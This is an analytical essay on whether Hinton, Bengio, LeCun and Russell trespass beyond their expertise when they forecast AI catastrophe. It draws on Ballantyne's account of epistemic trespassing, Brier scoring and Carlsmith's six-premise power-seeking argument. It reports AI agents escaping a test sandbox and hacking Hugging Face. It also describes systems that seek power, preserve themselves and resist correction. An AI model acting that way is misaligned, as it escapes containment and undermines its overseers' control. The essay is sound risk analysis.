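# Whether AI pioneers are epistemic trespassers on the societal risks of AI

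## The four scientists and the objection to their warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell are computer scientists whose research shaped modern artificial intelligence (AI). All four also speak publicly about AI's effects on society, including whether it will put people out of work, start arms races or cause human extinction. Politicians and journalists seek out their opinions. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton was among the experts at a closed briefing for US lawmakers in September 2026, and that he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

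Setting a deadline for Congress involves a claim about politics as well as about machines, and critics doubt that a career in computer science qualifies anyone to make it. They allege what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, which Nathan Ballantyne describes roughly as judging a question confidently in a field where one lacks the needed evidence or skills. Whether the charge applies depends first on the four men's expertise.

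### Four careers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun made their names with neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units joined by adjustable connections. A training procedure feeds the network examples and changes the strength of the connections until the outputs improve, so nobody writes out the rules it follows. For a long time this was a minority approach. When the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983, most of the field was trying to make machines reason by manipulating symbols. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls Hinton as the advocate of a maverick research programme.

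Hinton taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1982 to 1987. According to the university, in those years he co-authored an influential paper on backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. With Terrence Sejnowski, he also invented the Boltzmann machine, one of the first networks that could form their own internal representations of data. In 2012, at the University of Toronto, he and two graduate students built a network that could identify objects in pictures. Confino (2024) reports in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* that Google paid $44 million for the company that came out of this work, and that Hinton spent ten years there before retiring in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) split the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics equally between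 Hinton and John Hopfield for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hinton is a cognitive psychologist as well as a computer scientist, so human minds at least are within his expertise.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, the AI institute there. His group's research on language and translation contributed to the design of today's chatbots. In November 2026, CBS News described him as the most cited scientist alive (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, so part of his current technical work is on safety.

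LeCun, a professor at New York University, developed convolutional networks, a design suited to images, and first applied them to handwriting. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until he left to start AMI Labs. These three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) reproduces the citation, which credits them with the "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing.

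Russell's field is the theory of rational agents, systems that choose whichever action they expect to turn out best given what they know, and the use of probability to represent what they do not know. News reports often group him with the other three, but he is not a neural-network pioneer and did not share their award. In the early 1990s he and Eric Wefald worked out how a machine with limited computing time should decide which calculations are worth making. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. His expertise therefore bears most directly on what a capable system would do with a badly chosen goal, and less on the inner workings of any particular network.

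None of the four made a career in economics, political science or the study of war.

### What they now say

Hinton thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports this estimate and Hinton's defence of it. Bengio said in an interview that humanity is "losing control" of AI and that one extreme outcome could be humanity's destruction (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). At a summit in New Delhi, Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). LeCun told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

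Three of the four scientists are alarmed about the societal risks of AI and one is not. This disagreement divides a group that won a prize for the same work.

### The objection

A forecast that AI will wreck society requires knowing not only how to build a learning system but also how states, markets and institutions will behave once they have it. The forecast depends on how fast companies deploy the systems, whether rivals race each other, what legislators do and how the public reacts, and nothing in the mathematics of backpropagation bears on any of that. An engineer who understood the petrol engine perfectly in 1900 would have had no special insight into suburbs, oil politics or drink-driving laws.

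The objection is strongest against claims that are mostly about people. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it* reports Hinton's November 2026 warning that AI could open a huge gap between rich and poor and leave society "torn apart". Inequality and social conflict are subjects that economists and sociologists study. Other claims fall partly within computer science. Russell says that within a year open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could be as dangerous as handing weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Computer scientists can judge whether users are able to remove a model's safeguards, but other specialists would have to judge whether those users could then make a working biological weapon.

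Critics make this complaint in several forms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often writes against the claims of AI companies, made it about Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI might soon kill everyone. Coxon had worked inside two leading laboratories. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that Coxon could report what people there were thinking, but held that other things he said were "out of his expertise". He added that the media rarely make this distinction. Marcus was not writing about the four pioneers, but the distinction applies to them fairly easily.

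Michael I. Jordan, himself a pioneer of machine learning, criticizes Hinton directly. In an interview with Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he complained that Hinton had never created a company offering "real services for real people", and said that no step in Hinton's argument for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) was credible. Jordan prefers to treat AI as an economic and social phenomenon. His remark about companies is a little unfair to someone who spent a decade at Google, though he seems to mean products and customers, which research posts do not always involve. His second complaint is one machine-learning expert's objection to another's technical argument, not a charge of trespassing.

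### The first reply, and what it leaves open

Defenders answer that nobody else understands the technology as well, and that predicting its effects on society depends on judging what it will be able to do. An economist who underestimates AI will get the economics wrong too. One of Hinton's examples supports this defence. He told the Guardian that a few years ago people dismissed as science fiction the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another. "And it's all happened," he said. He was speaking after agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

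The reply is good but limited, because someone can understand a technology better than anyone else and still not understand it well enough to forecast its effects. Wright points out that even the people who build a neural network find it hard to see what goes on inside it, and therefore to predict how it will behave. Models learned to write computer code and to reason step by step as a by-product of training, and engineers refined these skills only after they had appeared. Wright doubts that Hinton himself saw in 1983 where his approach would lead, and Hinton has said that ten years ago he did not believe the technology would get this far.

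Another difficulty is that people with the same knowledge interpret the same events in opposite ways. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio calls the year's security incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did exactly what their operators had asked, that the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them) were leaky and badly designed, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Presumably both men understand how the agents worked. Much of their disagreement is about how companies behave, specifically whether they will build proper sandboxes under commercial pressure.

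This is why the objection applies to reassurance as much as to alarm. "Totally preventable" is a statement about engineering, and it is reassuring only if somebody will do the preventing. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun went further at an event in Seoul in October 2026. He said that, given suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, and that a system that suddenly dominates humanity cannot appear because AI advances gradually in many fields. Jets are safe because regulators, airlines and accident investigators have spent decades making them so. Whether AI will get institutions of that quality is a political forecast, and LeCun's prizes make him no better qualified than Hinton to make it.

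The objection also applies to Jordan. In the interview with Cerf, he says he is "almost certain" that businesses will turn to open-weight models and that this could threaten the existence of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a market forecast by a machine-learning scientist, though his research chair in markets and learning gives him a better claim to make it than most of his colleagues have.

### How to score a forecast

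If credentials do not settle who forecasts well, results might. Forecasting researchers ask people for probabilities and compare them with what happens. One measure is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

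The Brier score catches both faults. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; square it; then average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Suppose two people forecast whether a legislature will pass a certain AI law this year. One says 90%, the other says 60%, and the law fails. The first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second scores 0.6² = 0.36, so the more confident forecaster's score is more than twice as high. Had the law passed, the first would have scored 0.01 and the second 0.16. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

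Squaring means that a forecaster cannot gain by exaggerating. If someone believes the chance is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects uncertainty that remains whatever they announce, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they say 90% to sound impressive.

### What a 10% chance of extinction means

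Hinton's 10% to 20% looks like the same kind of number, but it cannot be scored the same way. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to apply the formula. If it does not, a forecast of 15% scores 0.0225 and a forecast of zero scores a perfect 0, but this is little evidence that the second forecaster knew better, because the first also thought survival was likely. Someone who initially found the two views equally plausible should, after seeing humanity survive, raise their confidence in the zero view only from 50% to about 54%. Forecasts of extinction also look wrong whenever anyone is able to check them. And "the coming decades" has no end date, so even the survivors could not say exactly when to score the forecast.

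Calibration is no help here, since it needs many comparable cases, and human history so far contains no extinction to count.

The number is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes something given everything they know. Such numbers are traditionally explained through bets. Someone who believes something at 10% regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. A ticket on extinction is worthless, because a winner could never collect. (Someone could instead pay the pessimist now and have them repay more later if the world is still there, but the terms the pessimist accepts will also depend on how badly they want the cash.) We therefore have to test what the number means through choices other than bets, and Hinton himself turns to such choices.

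Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the figure "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The two men are addressing different questions. Hinton's comparison shows that a 10% chance of total loss is intolerable, and that one need not think disaster likely in order to act. But it gives no reason to think that the chance is 10%. Anyone can check a bus's crash risk against accident records, but no such records exist for AI. Huang therefore has a point about where the number comes from, even though he sells the chips that AI runs on and has an interest in the answer.

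Trespassing in the sense at issue requires confidence, which Hinton often disclaims. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*; "I'm just sounding the alarm." His figure of a 10% to 20% chance implies that humanity will probably survive, which is a more modest claim than LeCun's statement that domination by AI cannot happen. Still, the range is rather narrow for a matter on which nobody really knows, since it excludes both 1% and 50%. No outcome can show whether the figure was right, so any evidence about how far to trust it has to come from the reasons behind it and from other forecasts on questions that have since been settled.

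## What epistemic trespassing is and what excuses it

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Later he announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies, found no such benefits and dismissed him as a crackpot. He accused them of fraud and careless science. Companies that sold vitamin C paid for his promotion of the vitamin and made fortunes from it. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, takes Pauling as a model case and asks what he did wrong. Being mistaken cannot be the whole answer, because experts are often mistaken in their own fields and an outsider can guess right.

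### Fields, experts and shared questions

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be far narrower than the subject of a university department. People count as experts in a field only if they have enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Prizes and job titles do not make anyone an expert in this sense. Experts can also be wrong. Newton held many false views but was still an expert on the physics of his day, because he had the available evidence and knew how to use it. Experts may also have no firm answer, since part of their competence is knowing which questions are still open.

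By this standard nobody is an expert on "AI" in general. Hinton, for example, is an expert on how neural networks learn. Expertise can also lapse. Since leaving Google, he may have fallen behind the engineers who build the newest systems.

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized if answering it requires evidence or skills from two or more fields. Finding out what caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A question can be hybridized even if only one profession has taken it up, because the term describes what is needed to answer it. Questions can also become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will mainly through definitions and thought experiments. Then neuroscientists and psychologists began producing evidence that seemed to bear on it, and a philosopher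 could become a trespasser by carrying on as before. Something similar has probably happened to AI researchers. How a learning system behaves was a question for computer science while the system stayed in a laboratory, but its behaviour now also depends on customers, companies and governments.

An expert can fall short on a hybridized question by lacking the relevant evidence, the relevant skills, or both. A computer scientist who predicts an arms race without having studied one lacks both. Another who is an excellent statistician but has never looked at employment data lacks only the evidence. A third who has all the employment figures but doesn't know how to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession lacks only the skills.

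### Why noticing a trespass should lower confidence

According to Ballantyne, if the computer scientist notices the gap, they should become less sure of their answer. They should recognize that the question needs the resources of two fields, that they have those of only one, and that this is not a reliable or responsible way to form a judgment.

This reasoning is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how someone arrived at a belief. It doesn't bear on whether the answer is true. Someone who reads 20 degrees on a thermometer and then learns that the thermometer is broken has reason to be less sure that it is 20 degrees, but no reason to think it is warmer or colder.

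Ballantyne accepts the objection that a single field's methods are sometimes good enough. A mechanic may know two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours, and can sensibly skip the long one if the quick one finds nothing. But this does not help someone who recognizes that a question is hybridized, because recognizing this gives them reason to doubt that one field's methods are enough.

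His principle applies to experts in one field who accept a claim but recognize that they lack another field's evidence about it, or the skills to evaluate that evidence. They have reason to become less confident in the claim, unless they have reason to accept a defence, which is a reason to think that they have broken no norm of good judgment. He leaves open how much less confident they should be.

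When the claim is a probability, the principle applies to low estimates of risk as much as to high ones. If Hinton trespassed in reaching his estimate of 10% to 20%, he should hold it less firmly and widen the range, but he need not lower it. If one scientist trespassed in reaching 90% and another in reaching 0.01%, both have reason to revise their estimates, probably towards each other.

### Three defences

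Ballantyne examines three defences and thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of them.

One defence of trespassing is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is sometimes true. Astrologers have evidence and skills that Ballantyne lacks, and he ignores them because he thinks their methods do not reliably establish anything. The defence also works if the other field's findings could only support the trespasser's view. But the evidence on contested questions usually supports more than one view, and people are quick to call research worthless if they do not do it themselves. Many philosophers outside Ballantyne's specialty have told him that one of its central puzzles is a waste of time. Anyone who suspects that a field is worthless should at least hear what its members say. A commenter on *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a post on the forum LessWrong,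 objects that the astrology example convinces only people who already think astrology worthless, and that one could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way.

Whether anyone builds an AI system more capable than any human, how soon, and with what precautions depends on today's companies and governments, which social scientists know about. A scientist who predicts catastrophe could argue that economists and political scientists have only studied human beings, so their findings will not apply to such a system. That is partly right, because if the system could outwit every institution on earth, the details of those institutions would hardly matter once it was running. But the findings still apply to decisions made before then, and they could make the outlook better as well as worse, since governments have restrained some dangerous technologies and failed to restrain others.

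Alternatively, trespassers may say that evidence from their own field settles the matter. Ballantyne's test is to ask why the argument then continues. On AI, the evidence would have to amount to something like a proof that a sufficiently capable system will escape control whatever people do. Hinton offers no such proof, and LeCun, who knows the technology as well as he does, rejects the conclusion. Attributing LeCun's dissent to stubbornness or commercial interest would require a psychological explanation, which computer science does not supply. LeCun would have the same trouble with his claim that no system could suddenly dominate humanity.

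The defence works better for the smaller claim that no known method guarantees control of a system much more capable than its makers. Computer scientists could establish this from their own evidence. The claim removes one reason for feeling safe, but it is not a prediction of catastrophe.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills transfer, because a good scientist has learned to think and thinking works everywhere. But even trespassers whose skills do transfer still lack the other field's evidence. It is also hard to know whether skills have transferred when someone has no track record in the new field. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to play bebop like Oscar Peterson, it is sensible to ask for a performance. General habits of good thinking also require knowledge of the subject. The advice to "consider other explanations" is useless to someone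 who does not know enough to think of any. Ballantyne also draws on experiments in which small changes of setting stopped people from applying what they had learned.

He makes an exception for experts who know that two fields share a deep structure, and Russell has the best claim of the four to that exception. The theory of rational agents might apply to a company or a state as well as to a machine. But people who study states are the ones to judge whether real states behave enough like the agents in the theory. Skill in designing neural networks seems less likely to help someone forecast what Congress will do.

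### What an outsider may still do

Ballantyne objects to confident answers to questions beyond one's competence, but he thinks it can be proper to investigate such questions. Hinton can ask whether AI might destroy humanity, read about it, urge other people to study it and point out weak arguments that AI is safe without trespassing. He trespasses when he confidently tells Congress how long humanity has left.

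The most thorough remedy is to learn the other field. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele studied enough of their work to judge what it implied for the philosophical debate. Few people do this. A more modest remedy is to answer only the part of a question that falls within one's own field, although that part often turns out to require knowledge of other fields too.

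Experts can also put their claims in conditional form, which Ballantyne counts as staying inside their own field. A computer scientist might say that if economists are right that firms will adopt AI agents as soon as these cost less than staff, then many firms will be running systems whose behaviour nobody can fully check. Economists are responsible for the claim about adoption, and the computer scientist for what follows from it. This works only when the link between the two parts belongs to the speaker's field. "If countries race to build superintelligence, humanity will die" is also a conditional, but its link depends on politics and war. A conditional also gives no overall probability of disaster until somebody says how likely the first half is, and an audience may well remember only the second half.

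Ballantyne suspects that most important questions cannot be answered without trespassing, and concludes that perhaps nobody should do it alone. He borrows the legal idea of an easement, a right to cross someone else's land. If a colleague from the other field tests an outsider's answer and finds that it sounds right, the outsider has better grounds for believing it. For example, before giving Congress a deadline, Hinton could ask someone who studies legislatures how long such measures take and what usually stops them. Ballantyne admits that an outsider may not be able to tell whether the colleague is representative, or whether equally qualified people disagree. A computer scientist worried about AI could probably easily find an economist who shares that worry, without knowing whether other economists do.

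### Disputes about the norm

Some philosophers think this account treats too many crossings as suspect. A cancer specialist might recommend a bone marrow transplant, and the blood specialist in charge of the patient might turn it down because she knows the patient cannot get the nutrition a transplant requires. Her decision is responsible because the two doctors share a great deal of medical knowledge and she can see the patient's whole condition. She does not need to claim that cancer medicine is irrelevant, that her own evidence is conclusive or that she has become a cancer specialist. On this view, an expert's authority declines gradually with distance from their own field.

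This helps the AI pioneers with some of their claims, but much less with those about inequality or war. The question of whether a company can seal a test environment is close to their own work, and after ten years at Google, Hinton presumably knows something about how a technology company makes decisions.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but they deny that this is enough. A justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. Deferring here means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously, and dissenting with caution. People acquire this know-how through long experience in a field, and trespassers almost always lack it.

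According to Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, an outsider can learn that neuroscientists should defer to physicists about how brain scanners work, but knowing how much weight to give findings from another field takes real expertise. Within her own field, a biologist will probably dismiss whole lines of research as dead ends because others have abandoned them, without having checked each one herself. A computer scientist could read every published study of automation and wages and still not know which results labour economists have stopped believing. Economists who write about AI have the same problem, since they may not know which test results AI researchers ignore. This seems a more serious difficulty for the pioneers than a lack of reading or intelligence, because they cannot make it up in a few months.

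In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices. Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who recognize that they are trespassing, and Pauling apparently never did. Ballantyne expects such failures to be common, because people who know little about a subject often lack the knowledge they would need to notice their ignorance. DiPaolo wants an account that condemns trespassers whether or not they admit what they are doing, and that explains why their being experts matters. A taxi driver who is certain that AI will kill everyone may know as little about politics as a Nobel laureate in physics does, but his passengers can easily dismiss him. The laureate's audience has good reason to trust him on some subjects and no easy way to tell where his expertise ends.

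One of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* had the same worry about colleagues who move from subject to subject without saying where their expertise lies, and thought that this damages their credibility on matters they do understand. The interviewees also found it hard to say where expertise stops. Some suggested that scientific training lets people discuss neighbouring fields much better than a layperson could.

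If the harm lies in misleading an audience, a warning might prevent it. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that experts speaking outside their expertise should say so when listeners may take them to be speaking with authority. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, recounts Gerken's example of a meteorologist who specializes in the composition of the atmosphere. She goes on local television to discuss global warming and ends up answering a question about marine life. Before giving her opinion, she should say that the subject is outside her expertise. Satta finds such a disclaimer sensible in a television interview but not in a courtroom, where the role of witness itself presents the speaker to jurors as an expert.

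Hinton does add caveats, but not quite the kind Gerken recommends. When he says that nobody really knows what will happen, he disclaims certainty but not expertise, and a listener could reasonably take the remark as an expert's judgment about what is known. To follow Gerken's advice, he would have to add that he speaks about inequality or Congress as a well-informed citizen.

Calling someone a trespasser assumes that somebody can tell whose field is whose. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who decides. One of Ballantyne's trespassers is the biologist Richard Dawkins, whom philosophers of religion accuse of ignoring the real issues in their subject. Smith points out that Dawkins has made religion the main subject of his career for at least a decade, and that clergy and sociologists might have as good a claim to it as philosophers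 do. In practice, he says, experts are people whom other experts accept as experts. A group can therefore be accepted as the experts on a subject without knowing much about it, which he calls epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists who kept promising that their theory would be testable, and a school of macroeconomists whose members won Nobel prizes for models that bore little resemblance to reality.

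Smith also complains that Ballantyne considers the harms of trespassing but ignores its benefits. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued against official guidance on masks, and the experts later admitted she had been right. In a study Smith cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters each thought of more novel ways to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear when the problem was another group's rather than their own.

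Ballantyne can partly answer this objection. He defines expertise by evidence and skills, so squatters are not experts in his sense, even if they call one another experts. He also has no quarrel with outsiders who suggest ideas, which is all that the roofers and skaters did. Tufekci is a harder case, but she was picked as an example after she had proved right, and Smith concedes that plenty of cranks were trespassing on the same subject at the time. Smith's objection still matters when anyone tries to apply Ballantyne's definition. Smith notes that chemists can show their expertise by making useful things happen on demand, but nobody can show expertise in forecasting human extinction that way.

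### A field with no resident experts

The best defence of the pioneers is that trespassing requires entering someone else's field, and AI catastrophe may not be anyone's. No such catastrophe has happened, so no profession has studied one or has a record of predicting them. Political scientists know about past arms races, but none of those involved a weapon that could make its own plans. Economists know how earlier machines changed employment. Neither group is obviously better placed than Hinton to say whether humanity will survive.

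Ballantyne counts any set of questions as a field, so the societal risks of AI are one, but the field may have no experts. Researchers in AI safety might object that they have worked on these questions for years. They surely know the arguments better than most people, and they might qualify as experts in the way Newton did, by having what evidence there is and knowing how to use it. If so, their expertise should include knowing how little the evidence settles. Smith's worry about squatters also applies to them, because they vouch for one another on a question where no result could yet have proved them wrong. They may not be squatters, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

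If nobody has enough evidence to answer the question reliably, no specialist can tell Hinton to leave the subject to the real experts, but that doesn't entitle him to be as confident as he likes. Trespassers ought to be modest mainly because they lack what they need to answer the question reliably. If everyone lacks it, everyone ought to be modest, including Hinton, LeCun, and any economist who is sure that AI will turn out to be one more ordinary technology.

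Experts can be modest about what they know outside their field and still speak up. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* contrasts vaccination, where experts from other fields should mostly defer, with the coronavirus, where conduct that would be irresponsible about vaccines may be obligatory. When there is no settled opinion to defer to, someone who sees a danger may have a duty to speak. This supports the pioneers in raising the alarm about AI, but less clearly in putting a narrow range of numbers on the risk.

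Modesty does not automatically lead to a low estimate of the risk either, because the default depends on which past cases AI is compared with. A sceptic may point to the many failed predictions of the end of the world and say that, when nobody knows, the sensible default is close to zero. Someone else could point to cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one, and get a much higher default. No field has the evidence to choose between these comparisons with confidence.

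The defence also covers only the question as a whole. Specialists have studied legislatures, labour markets and biological weapons for decades, so the defence does not excuse a computer scientist who makes confident claims about any of these.

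## The separate questions inside a prediction of AI catastrophe

Whether AI will destroy humanity depends on several smaller questions. What will AI systems be able to do, and when? Can their makers control the goals they pursue? Will companies and governments use the systems even if their makers can't control those goals? Will institutions notice problems and respond in time, and how bad will the damage be if they don't? No profession has evidence on all of these questions. Someone who gives a single probability of catastrophe has in effect answered them all, perhaps without realizing it.

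Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, took the questions one at a time and put a probability on each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021, updated 2022). The report covers one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power for themselves.

### Six premises

Carlsmith calls the systems he has in mind APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they model the world well enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system whose goal is slightly wrong could have a reason to resist the people trying to correct it, even without hating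 anyone.

His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | What it claims | Carlsmith's probability | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Technology |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Both |
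| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Technology |
| Large-scale failure | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Society |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Society |
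| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Ethics |

The total is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so people could survive one. Hinton's 10% to 20% is his estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity by any route, so it is not directly comparable to an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe.

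In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so a reader cannot tell which of those estimates had changed. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* kept the higher figure. When he left for Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's entire future, without the 2070 deadline. Some of the change seems to have come from his giving less weight to his gut feeling that nothing so strange would happen, a shift he explained in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*.

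### Who has evidence on each premise

The last column of the table is not Carlsmith's, but the reasons he gives for his numbers make the sorting fairly easy.

Feasibility is mainly a technical question. AI researchers know best what systems can do now and probably what they will do next year, although progress over decades also depends on how much investors will spend on chips. Carlsmith based his 65% estimate on his colleagues' investigations and expert opinion. It looks low after five years of rapid progress. Raising it to 100% and leaving his other estimates unchanged gives a total probability of catastrophe of 7.9%.

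Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, is also a technical problem, but many people in machine learning know little about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that self-preservation and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, though worried people may read more about them. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, so the percentages are rough. The survey is still a reason not to treat every machine-learning scientist as an authority on whether people can control advanced AI, though it doesn't count against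 Bengio and Russell, who work on the safety of AI goals.

The premise about incentives depends on engineering as well as economics. Carlsmith's main doubt about it is an engineering one, that perhaps collections of narrow systems could do most of the useful work without any planning or strategic awareness. Economists know what firms will pay for, but they need engineers to tell them which designs can deliver it.

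Large-scale failure depends much more on people, since somebody has to use a dangerous system. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans, keeping them in a laboratory and rewarding them with food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines and winning business strategies, but would seize power if they saw an advantage in it. In a pandemic, people would face enormous pressure to use them, and companies that refused would lose to competitors that used them.

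Whether firms behave like this is an empirical question about industries, and the evidence is mixed. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, but Carlsmith notes that they have not raced to the bottom on safety, perhaps because of regulation and legal liability. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly, which gives other manufacturers a reason to be careful. Climate change is a less comforting precedent, because emitters do not bear most of the harm they cause. Economists and historians of industry can say which of these cases AI resembles, and so can people who have watched AI companies decide what to release, as Hinton presumably did at Google.

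Disempowerment requires a far bigger disaster than one that causes a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world would still have its armies, courts and power switches. Carlsmith expects earlier and smaller incidents, which he calls "warning shots", such as systems breaking out of contained environments or gaining access to resources without permission. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did both, although LeCun denies that they did anything their operators had not asked for.

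Warnings do not always lead to action. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on it in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem. Yet Carlsmith thinks someone in 1950 would have expected many more nuclear weapons than exist today. Countries have also mostly refrained from human cloning. Political scientists and historians have studied such cases, and know more than Hinton or LeCun does about why some warnings work.

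The last premise, that permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, falls under moral philosophy. Someone might deny it if they expected the AI systems to create a good future. Carlsmith doubts this, and adds that sharing power with machines might one day be right, but only if people choose it.

### Moving the numbers

With Carlsmith's other values unchanged, setting both social premises, large-scale failure and disempowerment, to 20% lowers the total to 0.8%. Setting both to 80% raises it to 12.6%. Changing only the two technical premises, feasibility and alignment difficulty, gives the same results, because Carlsmith happened to give each pair the same two probabilities, 65% and 40%.

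On his figures, doubt about society matters exactly as much as the same amount of doubt about technology. But people may doubt one more than the other. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, about Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith reported their 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They found the technical premises more likely than he did, at 80% for feasibility and 58% for alignment difficulty, but put large-scale failure at only 25% and disempowerment at 5%.

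| Values used | Total |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's throughout | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters' for the two technical premises, Carlsmith's for the rest | 9.2% |
| Superforecasters' for the two social premises, Carlsmith's for the rest | 0.25% |

Replacing Carlsmith's technical figures with the superforecasters' nearly doubles his total, while replacing his social figures with theirs divides it by about 21. So they disagree mainly about what happens once dangerous systems exist. Some of the forecasters may have given low social figures because they doubted the systems' abilities, not because they trusted institutions. Skill at forecasting elections also does not make anyone an expert on AI disasters. Still, a debate confined to neural networks would leave out most of this disagreement.

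If AI researchers proved both technical premises, the probability of catastrophe would still be very uncertain. Carlsmith's overall estimate would rise to about 20%, but varying the social premises between 20% and 80% would move it anywhere from 3% to 49%. If researchers instead showed that safe systems are as easy to build as dangerous ones, the alignment premise would be false and this argument for catastrophe would fail, whatever politicians did. AI scientists are therefore better placed to rule out this kind of catastrophe than to predict it. This ought to help LeCun, but he would have to show that highly capable systems will be easy to control.

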